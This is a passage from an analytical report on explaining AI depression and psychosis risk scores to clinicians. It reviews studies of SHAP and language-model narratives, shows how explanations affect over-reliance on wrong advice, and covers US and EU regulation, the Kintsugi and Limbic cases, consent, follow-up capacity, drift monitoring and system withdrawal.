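Fong and colleagues developed their explanations of psychosis risk with clinicians. Their system, CHiRPE, draws on about 940 interviews with 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 clinics. Software sorts each interview into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness, and a language model summarises what the person said about each. A classifier labels each summary, and the majority label becomes the overall result. SHAP shows which words in the summaries most influenced the classifier. Twenty-eight experts rated seven ways of presenting this information, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

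| Format | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words coloured in | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One written narrative | 4.08 |
| Narratives for several symptom areas | 4.21 |
| One sentence selected by its SHAP values | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly disliked the word-level formats, but the differences among the four highest-rated formats could easily be due to chance. In their comments, they also favoured brevity, and several wanted bullet points or fragments instead of paragraphs.

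The ratings come from a questionnaire whose introduction described CHiRPE as more than 90% accurate and called this very exciting. The experts didn't assess any patients, so the study can't show whether they would have spotted a wrong result. One of them asked whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. This matters because the classifier takes the language model's summary as its input, and SHAP explains the classifier's response to that text. In the paper's example, a summary sentence describes dwelling on past problems that "significantly impact" the person's daily life, but the person is quoted as saying that it "affects little things in life". Other parts of the interview may justify the stronger wording, but a clinician would read the summary sentence as the patient's evidence when it is partly the language model's interpretation.

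An automatic check by Fong and colleagues also found that 6.76% of statements in the narratives contradicted their source. If a narrative has three statements and the errors are independent, about one narrative in five contains a contradiction. The experts' high ratings don't reflect these errors because a reader can't see them without the transcript.

Other studies rely even more on ratings. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report combining SHAP with a language model's text increased their trust in a system that detects irregular heartbeats, and nine said they would be comfortable using it. Trust is useful only if it rises more when the system is right than when it is wrong, which this kind of survey doesn't measure.

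### Explanations and clinicians' accuracy

Experiments that test clinicians' decisions have had less encouraging results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of people in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, each clinician reviewed nine cases, with 226 clinicians receiving explanations alongside the AI's predictions and 231 receiving predictions alone.

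Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and adding explanations didn't make up for the loss. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but showing clinicians this evidence that the model was unreliable made little difference.

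In the experiment closest to mental-health care, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made four of the 12 wrong, for example by recommending venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure. Some recommendations came with no explanation, some with an uninformative one (that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes), some with four features of the patient's history, and some with prescribing rules of thumb. Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored every drug for every patient as 0,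 0.5 or 1.

Clinicians averaged 0.357 alone and 0.356 with recommendations, although accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Right recommendations raised the average to 0.384, a difference that could be chance, and wrong ones lowered it to 0.299. The lowest average, 0.262, came from wrong recommendations accompanied by a list of patient features, the format most like SHAP. This was the only explanation format in which clinicians scored significantly lower with wrong advice than with no advice, though the differences between formats were too small to rank them with confidence.

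This would have been hard to predict from the clinicians' opinions. They were about equally confident in every condition, and they rated wrong recommendations that came with a feature list as slightly more helpful than other wrong ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who knew machine learning well rated the recommendations as more useful, but they followed them in only 5% of cases, compared with 34% among those who didn't know it at all.

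In image-reading studies, explanations have usually added little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, predictions raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations brought no further significant gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised accuracy among 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 34 did better with them and 20 did worse. These results suggest that explanations help slightly on average but don't help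 many individual clinicians.

### Experiments with text from language models

Researchers have recently begun to test whether fluent text works better than heat maps or feature lists. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with skin images. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether a mole was melanoma. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a much wider range. Participants saw either the AI's prediction alone or the prediction with a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model (GPT-4V).

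The public's results can be compared with those of Jacobs and colleagues because both experiments measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to having no AI.

| Experiment | Advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians choosing antidepressants, with a list of patient features | Right | +3.7 | +4.0 |
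| | Wrong | −5.9 | −9.5 |
| Members of the public judging moles, with a language model's text | Right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| | Wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |

In the mole experiment, text explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. On average, people gained more with text (7.7 points, against 4.8 without) because the AI was right on about 10 of every 12 images. The table implies that text beats the bare prediction only when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In the screening example, only 26% of flags are right, so people would do about 3.6 points worse with text than with the bare prediction.

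These numbers can't be applied directly to screening, because they come from members of the public rather than doctors, and because a flag is a request to look more closely. But they show why the mix of cases matters. Most people whom a screening system doesn't flag don't have the condition, so persuasive text about them would do little harm. But a practice will mainly read narratives about flagged patients, and the system is wrong about most of those patients.

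The physicians behaved differently. The prediction alone helped them most, raising accuracy by about 26 percentage points from 11.5%, while the language model's text raised it by about 18, though the difference between the formats could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly affected them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but physicians who were right about one time in nine without help had little accuracy to lose. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the students judged the same kind of images and followed the AI more.

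Timing also mattered. When physicians saw the AI's output with a language model's text before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which is a concern for clinics that plan to show narratives to patients.

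*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable trial. The trial randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The first group had no AI, the second saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone.

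Spitzer and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the plain diagnosis in 30.6%. The reasoning did protect them better than the list of five, whose top suggestion they followed in 80% of such cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%, so this group had better advice. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant. This comparison is strict, because it leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, but it means the trial can't separate the effect of good explanations from that of good diagnoses.

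These language models explained a diagnosis from an image. None of the experiments tested a narrative written from SHAP values about a mental-health risk score. Fong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues that compared SHAP with clinician-friendly explanations and, according to its title, found effects on clinicians' decisions. For screening, the important question is whether such effects improve those decisions.

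### What narratives could still add

Kandala and colleagues doubt that doctors have time to interpret a chart. But in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many clinicians who treat heart disease valued SHAP charts for giving a quick overview. Some didn't know what a SHAP value was, but a brief explanation resolved this. Text also takes time to read. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology trial averaged 189 words, or about 45 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. Xu and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues took decision time into account in some analyses, but neither set out to show that text is quicker than a chart.

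The evidence on understanding is better. Besides the ratings by Fong and colleagues' experts, the physicians in the skin experiment were better at judging whether their own answers were right when they had the language model's text. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A doctor who can tell when her answer may be wrong can ask for a second opinion, so this could matter even if her first answer is no more accurate.

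A narrative might also make a score easier to challenge than a bar chart would. A patient who hears that irregular bedtimes raised her score can reply that she works nights. However, the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues didn't challenge a model that was plainly using the wrong features. The explanations they saw were images. A sentence stating that the prediction rested on bone density might have been easier to reject, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

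### A study of doctors' decisions

A good study would use real past patients who have given consent and had a diagnostic interview, so that the researchers know who was depressed. General practitioners would read each patient's history and the system's output, then decide whether to send the patient for a full assessment. The researchers would randomly assign each doctor to one of four formats:

- the score alone
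- the score and a SHAP chart
- the score and a fixed template
- the score and a narrative by a language model

The template is there because a narrative that beats only a bar chart may owe its advantage to being in words.

Every doctor should see wrong scores as well as right ones, so that the researchers can tell whether a narrative makes a wrong score more persuasive. The mix should resemble practice. For example, 16 of 20 cases could be flagged patients, four of them depressed, and the other four could be unflagged patients, two of them depressed. This includes more missed cases than a clinic would see, which the researchers can correct by weighting. The wrong scores should be the model's own errors, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Two further cases could contain a fault that an explanation ought to expose, such as a score calculated from another patient's recording. A narrative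 that mentions very slow speech should then puzzle a doctor whose notes describe a talkative patient.

Doctors should record a decision before they see the score and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often doctors drop a correct decision to follow a wrong score (over-reliance) and how often they ignore a correct score. Deciding first may itself reduce over-reliance, as the results on timing suggest, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more when they came before doctors had formed a view. A random half of the doctors in each format should therefore see the score from the start.

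The main outcome should combine the correct referrals with the unnecessary ones. Suppose the study produces these invented results for 100 flagged patients:

| Outcome | Score alone | Score and narrative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed patients sent for assessment, out of 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Other patients sent for assessment, out of 74 | 40 | 60 |
| Net benefit at a 25% threshold | 22 − 40/3 = 8.7 | 24 − 60/3 = 4.0 |

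Using the narrative identifies two more depressed patients but leads to 20 more unnecessary assessments. At the practice's threshold, three unnecessary assessments cancel out one correct one, so the narrative is the worse choice even if doctors trust it more and prefer reading it.

Explanations also affect staff time, mostly by changing these decisions. If a narrative took half a minute longer to read than a bare score, reading them for the 248 people flagged in every 1,000 would add about two hours to the practice's work. Sending 20 more of every 100 flagged patients for a half-hour assessment would add about 25 hours.

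Such a study needs more doctors than most of the experiments above had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 50%, it needs about 385 decisions on wrong scores in each format. Each doctor makes 12 such decisions about flagged patients, but decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. A modest correlation of 0.1 between them roughly doubles the number of decisions needed, which means about 70 doctors per format and 280 in all. The radiology trial had between 23 and 30 doctors in each group.

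Written cases also leave out the part of the consultation where an explanation might be most useful, because a doctor reading a file can't ask the patient why her bedtimes are irregular. Some of the doctors could instead see actors playing the patients. Each actor would have an innocent reason for one of the inputs and mention it only if asked. The researchers could then count how often these doctors ask about that input and how often the answer changes their decision.

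## Putting a system into use and keeping watch on it

Suppose the practice's system has passed its tests, including a silent run on the practice's own patients. Before any doctor sees a score, the developer has to write down the intended use: whom the system screens, what the score estimates, who reads it and what that person does next. For the 52-year-old's practice, the statement could read:

> The system estimates the probability that an adult with no diagnosis of depression is currently depressed, using a two-minute recording, 28 days of phone and watch data, and the medical record. General practitioners use it to decide whom to assess. It is not for emergencies, for under-18s or for predicting suicide.

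Regulators start from this statement, and small changes to it can alter which rules apply.

### American rules on decision support

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it applies the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. The software must meet four conditions:

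1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a system such as a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

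A speech model fails the first of the four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis. A speech-based tool is therefore regulated no matter how well it explains its results.

Explanations can make a difference to a tool that uses only patient records.

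| Tool | Likely status in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Speech-based depression score for a doctor | Device |
| Records-based risk score for a doctor, with its basis fully described | Possibly exempt |
| The same score with only a list of its main inputs | Device |
| Records-based warning of a suicide attempt in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Any of these scores shown to the patient instead of a professional | Device |

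The second row is based on an analogy with software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on that software, but it might treat a score for current depression more strictly because such a score is closer to a diagnosis.

Software that uses phone and watch data is harder to classify. The FDA counts repeated sensor measurements as a pattern, so software that analyses a continuous heart-rate trace would not be exempt from regulation. But the FDA does exempt software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options. It still regulates cardiovascular software that adds genetic data of no established relevance, and a developer might struggle to show that the relevance of night-time phone unlocks is any better established.

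To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and its data in plain language, report the validation results, and point out missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because doctors can't find out which variables influenced its suggestions. SHAP values could provide that information, but the software also fails because it leaves out details of its inputs and validation data. The third patient's narrative, which gives three inputs and their averages, would need much more supporting information. The FDA also suggests usability testing in some cases, but its recommendations don't mention checking that an explanation matches the model. A fluent narrative that names the wrong inputs could therefore appear to meet the condition.

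A doctor with only minutes to act can't review much. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which grows under time pressure. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A 24-hour warning clearly qualifies, but a 30-day suicide-risk score like Vanderbilt's is harder to classify.

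Software that advises patients or caregivers meets the definition of a medical device, even if it explains its advice well. The FDA may choose not to enforce its rules on some low-risk products under separate policies.

### The November 2025 advisory committee

In November 2025, the FDA asked outside advisers about generative AI in mental-health devices. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition, according to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) includes products intended to diagnose a psychiatric condition in its definition of digital mental-health devices. A depression-screening device that uses a language model to write its explanations would probably raise many of the same questions.

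The committee mainly discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot, not written explanations of risk scores. Members thought a version that diagnosed people without a clinician would be much riskier than one available on prescription. Diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they didn't believe current systems could do this reliably. A screening tool avoids part of this problem if it sends people to a doctor rather than giving them a result at home.

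One member, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias. If he is right, a sentence such as "the score is not a diagnosis" at the end of a narrative offers little protection.

### European rules and their dates

In the European Union, medical-device law and the AI Act both apply. Most AI software that informs a diagnosis needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that this requirement automatically makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Its developers must then meet requirements for data quality, risk management, documentation, human oversight, logging, accuracy and monitoring after release.

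Most of these duties aren't yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed them, but several other rules already apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rule | Applies from | Screening tools it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 | Those that employers, schools or universities use to infer emotions |
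| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 | Those that count as emotion recognition |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Probably any whose explanations come from a language model |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | Those with a listed use |
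| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Most tools for clinics |

It is unclear whether a depression score counts as emotion recognition under the AI Act. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a voice. Depression is an illness, so a developer can argue that the definition doesn't apply. That argument is harder to make for a model with an input called "sadness in the voice", such as one that Lyberatos and colleagues tested.

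Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. A doctor could give this explanation without SHAP values. The right covers the Act's listed high-risk uses, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Most patients screened at a clinic would therefore not have this right, though someone whose health insurer used the same score to set a price probably would. The 2026 changes didn't postpone Article 86, but the rules for classifying listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so the article may have little effect before then.

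A device on the market before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives developers a reason to leave an ageing model alone when they should retrain it. The rules may change again, because the European Commission has proposed regulating AI devices mainly through medical-device law. In a progress report, the Council of the EU expects the European Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027.

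### Kintsugi

The American company Kintsugi built software that looked for signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech. Its founder, Grace Chang, described the project to the FDA's advisers in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*. The company had met FDA staff once a year from 2022 to 2025 to discuss the reference standard, trial design and required accuracy. It was preparing a De Novo request, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Its main trial compared the software with structured clinical interviews, a comparison most speech studies lack.

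Chang's slides report that 35% of the trial's results were indeterminate, but they don't include the trial's accuracy. Chang argued that giving 65% of patients a result would be a huge improvement, because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include screening. Suppose the software had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, the figures Chang's slides give as a lower bound. Among 1,000 patients, 80 of them depressed, 350 would get no result. If depressed patients were as likely as the others to get an indeterminate result, the software would correctly flag 39 people and wrongly flag 150. It would find about half of the depressed patients, and about one flag in five would be correct.

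By February 2026, Kintsugi had closed and released its research and models to the public. Chang wrote in a farewell, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, that the company had spent $30 million in total. The farewell also mentions "the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could take to mean that the FDA had cleared the software. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed its request. The FDA therefore never ruled on the software, and the closure is not evidence that the software failed to detect depression.

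### Limbic

Limbic Access is much more widely used. About 40% of the services in NHS Talking Therapies, England's programme for anxiety and depression, use this chatbot, according to *Information about the technologies* from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. It is certified in the UK as a Class IIa device, meaning low to medium risk.

People reach the chatbot when they seek help. On the website of one service in Surrey, it pops up and helps visitors refer themselves (Surrey and Borders Partnership, 2023). It asks about their symptoms, gives them the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, and writes a report for the clinician who will assess them. The service pays between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral.

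The chatbot can also suggest which disorder a person has. The company's *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world* (Carrington, 2023) claims 93% accuracy across eight common disorders. Telling disorders apart among people who have asked for help is a different task from finding depression among people who haven't, so the figure is little evidence of how well the chatbot would screen. NICE did not assess this function because, under the NHS manual, services should not assign a problem to anyone before a clinician has fully assessed them.

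Limbic's success doesn't show that the NHS would accept a depression score based on someone's voice, because its chatbot uses questionnaires that clinicians already trust, and patients know what they are telling it.

### Consent and sensitive data

Chang's slides describe Kintsugi's software as running in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". A patient can't refuse something she doesn't know about, so the practice should tell her before the call that software will analyse her voice for signs of depression and that refusing won't affect her care. It should ask separately about each kind of data, since she may accept a recording but not location tracking. Anyone else in the recording, such as a partner who comes to the appointment, also needs to be told.

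Removing names does little to make these data anonymous. A voice can identify its owner, and a month of locations usually reveals where someone lives, works, worships and receives medical care. A practice could delete each recording once the software has calculated its features, but it could not then test a new speech recogniser on old recordings. One compromise is to keep a few hundred recordings from patients who agree to this use and delete the rest.

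Checking a system for fairness requires some sensitive data. The European Union's 2026 rule changes let developers and users of AI systems process data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

The same score could do more harm outside a clinic. An employer that screened its whole workforce would probably be wrong about most of the people it flagged, and staff who refused would stand out. An insurer could raise someone's premium because of a false alarm. A consent form signed at work is weak protection, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The practice's contract should therefore bar the developer from sharing scores, recordings or features with employers and insurers, and from using them for anything beyond the stated purpose.

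### Following up people who screen positive

Someone has to assess the people the system flags. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that promotes new technology, gives an average wait of 22 days for a clinical assessment but doesn't date the figure. Suppose the practice screens 100 people a week and flags 25, but can assess only 15. The queue grows by 10 a week, and after ten weeks a newly flagged patient waits nearly seven weeks. Before it starts, the practice should decide whether to screen only 60 people a week, raise the cut-off and miss more depressed patients, or hire staff.

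Some people can't wait in a queue. A patient may mention suicide in a recording that nobody hears until Monday. The practice needs either to have someone check such recordings the same day or to tell patients clearly, before they start speaking, that nobody is listening and where to get urgent help. At the FDA meeting, one committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-oversight requirement with too few staff. An industry speaker replied that regulators should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

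The doctor can still assess a patient the system doesn't flag, and the screen should make this as easy as assessing a flagged patient.

### Drift and changes of version

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it, because patients, phones and medical coding all change. The easiest figure to watch is the share of patients the system flags. If the practice expects 24.8%, the share in a group of 1,000 patients will usually fall between 22% and 27.5% by chance alone, so 31% would need investigating. In a weekly group of 100, chance can produce anything from about 16% to 33%, so weekly alarms would mostly be due to chance.

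The flag rate can change because more people are depressed, because the software changed, or because everyone is walking less in winter. To find out which, the practice has to compare scores with assessments, but it mostly assesses flagged patients. If the system's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the share of unflagged patients with depression would rise only from about 2% to 4%. Assessing 100 unflagged patients wouldn't reliably reveal that difference, so the developer needs larger checks that pool patients from several clinics.

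Planned changes are easier to test than unexpected ones. Before switching to a new speech recogniser, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and count how many patients' risk scores move across the cut-off. A new phone changes the recording itself, so it needs a different test, such as having volunteers record themselves on the old and new phones at once.

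A new version of the language model is the easiest change to miss, because checks on the scores will not detect it. The scores and SHAP values stay the same, but the narratives may begin to reverse signs or suggest causes. The language models that Van den Bulck and colleagues compared differed widely in how often they got the sign right. The developer should keep the same version where the supplier allows it, and otherwise rerun a stored set of cases every week. About 200 cases should be enough, including some with surprising attributions, which language models tend to "correct". Even if none of the 200 narratives contains an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%.

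A new version may also write more persuasive explanations, even if they contain no mistakes. The practice can detect this by tracking the share of flagged patients whom doctors refer for assessment. If that share jumps after an update while the risk scores stay the same, the wording is a likely cause.

To trace such problems, the system should save the following together for each patient:

- the score, the cut-off and any missing data
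- the input values, the attributions and the background data behind them
- the prompt and the exact text that the doctor saw
- the version of every model and of the speech recogniser
- what the doctor decided

The developer can then rerun an old case and see which part has changed.

| What differs when the developer reruns a saved case | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Score, attributions and text | New speech recogniser or risk model |
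| Attributions and text, but not the score | New background data, or random variation in SHAP |
| Text only | New language model or prompt, or random variation in its output |

If the software stored only the scores, the last two rows would be invisible. The log is a sensitive medical record and needs the same protection as the recordings.

Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should do this work. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, wanted developers to test their own systems continuously and the FDA to audit how they do it. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine drift before authorising a device. The two ideas are compatible. Under an existing FDA framework, the predetermined change control plan, a developer describes in advance its planned updates and how it will test them. In the European Union, the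 Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

### Withdrawing a system

The practice should agree in advance on what would make it switch the system off, such as a set number of harmful narratives, a queue longer than four weeks, or a local check in which the score did no better than the PHQ-9. It also needs a replacement it can use the same day, and a paper PHQ-9 is enough.

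Sometimes the supplier shuts down before the system is retired. An app from the start-up Clarigent Health analysed counselling sessions in more than 80 Cincinnati schools to judge students' suicide risk. By early 2025, two months after a newspaper investigation, the company had apparently closed its office and website, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. A contract should therefore settle who keeps the recordings and logs, when the supplier must delete its copies, and how much notice it must give. It should also settle who pays for harm. Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily told the FDA's advisers that the organisations using AI tools usually bear this cost, not the developers.

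A clinic can still download Kintsugi's models for free. But no company is now responsible for monitoring them, correcting errors or warning users, so the clinic would have to do this itself.
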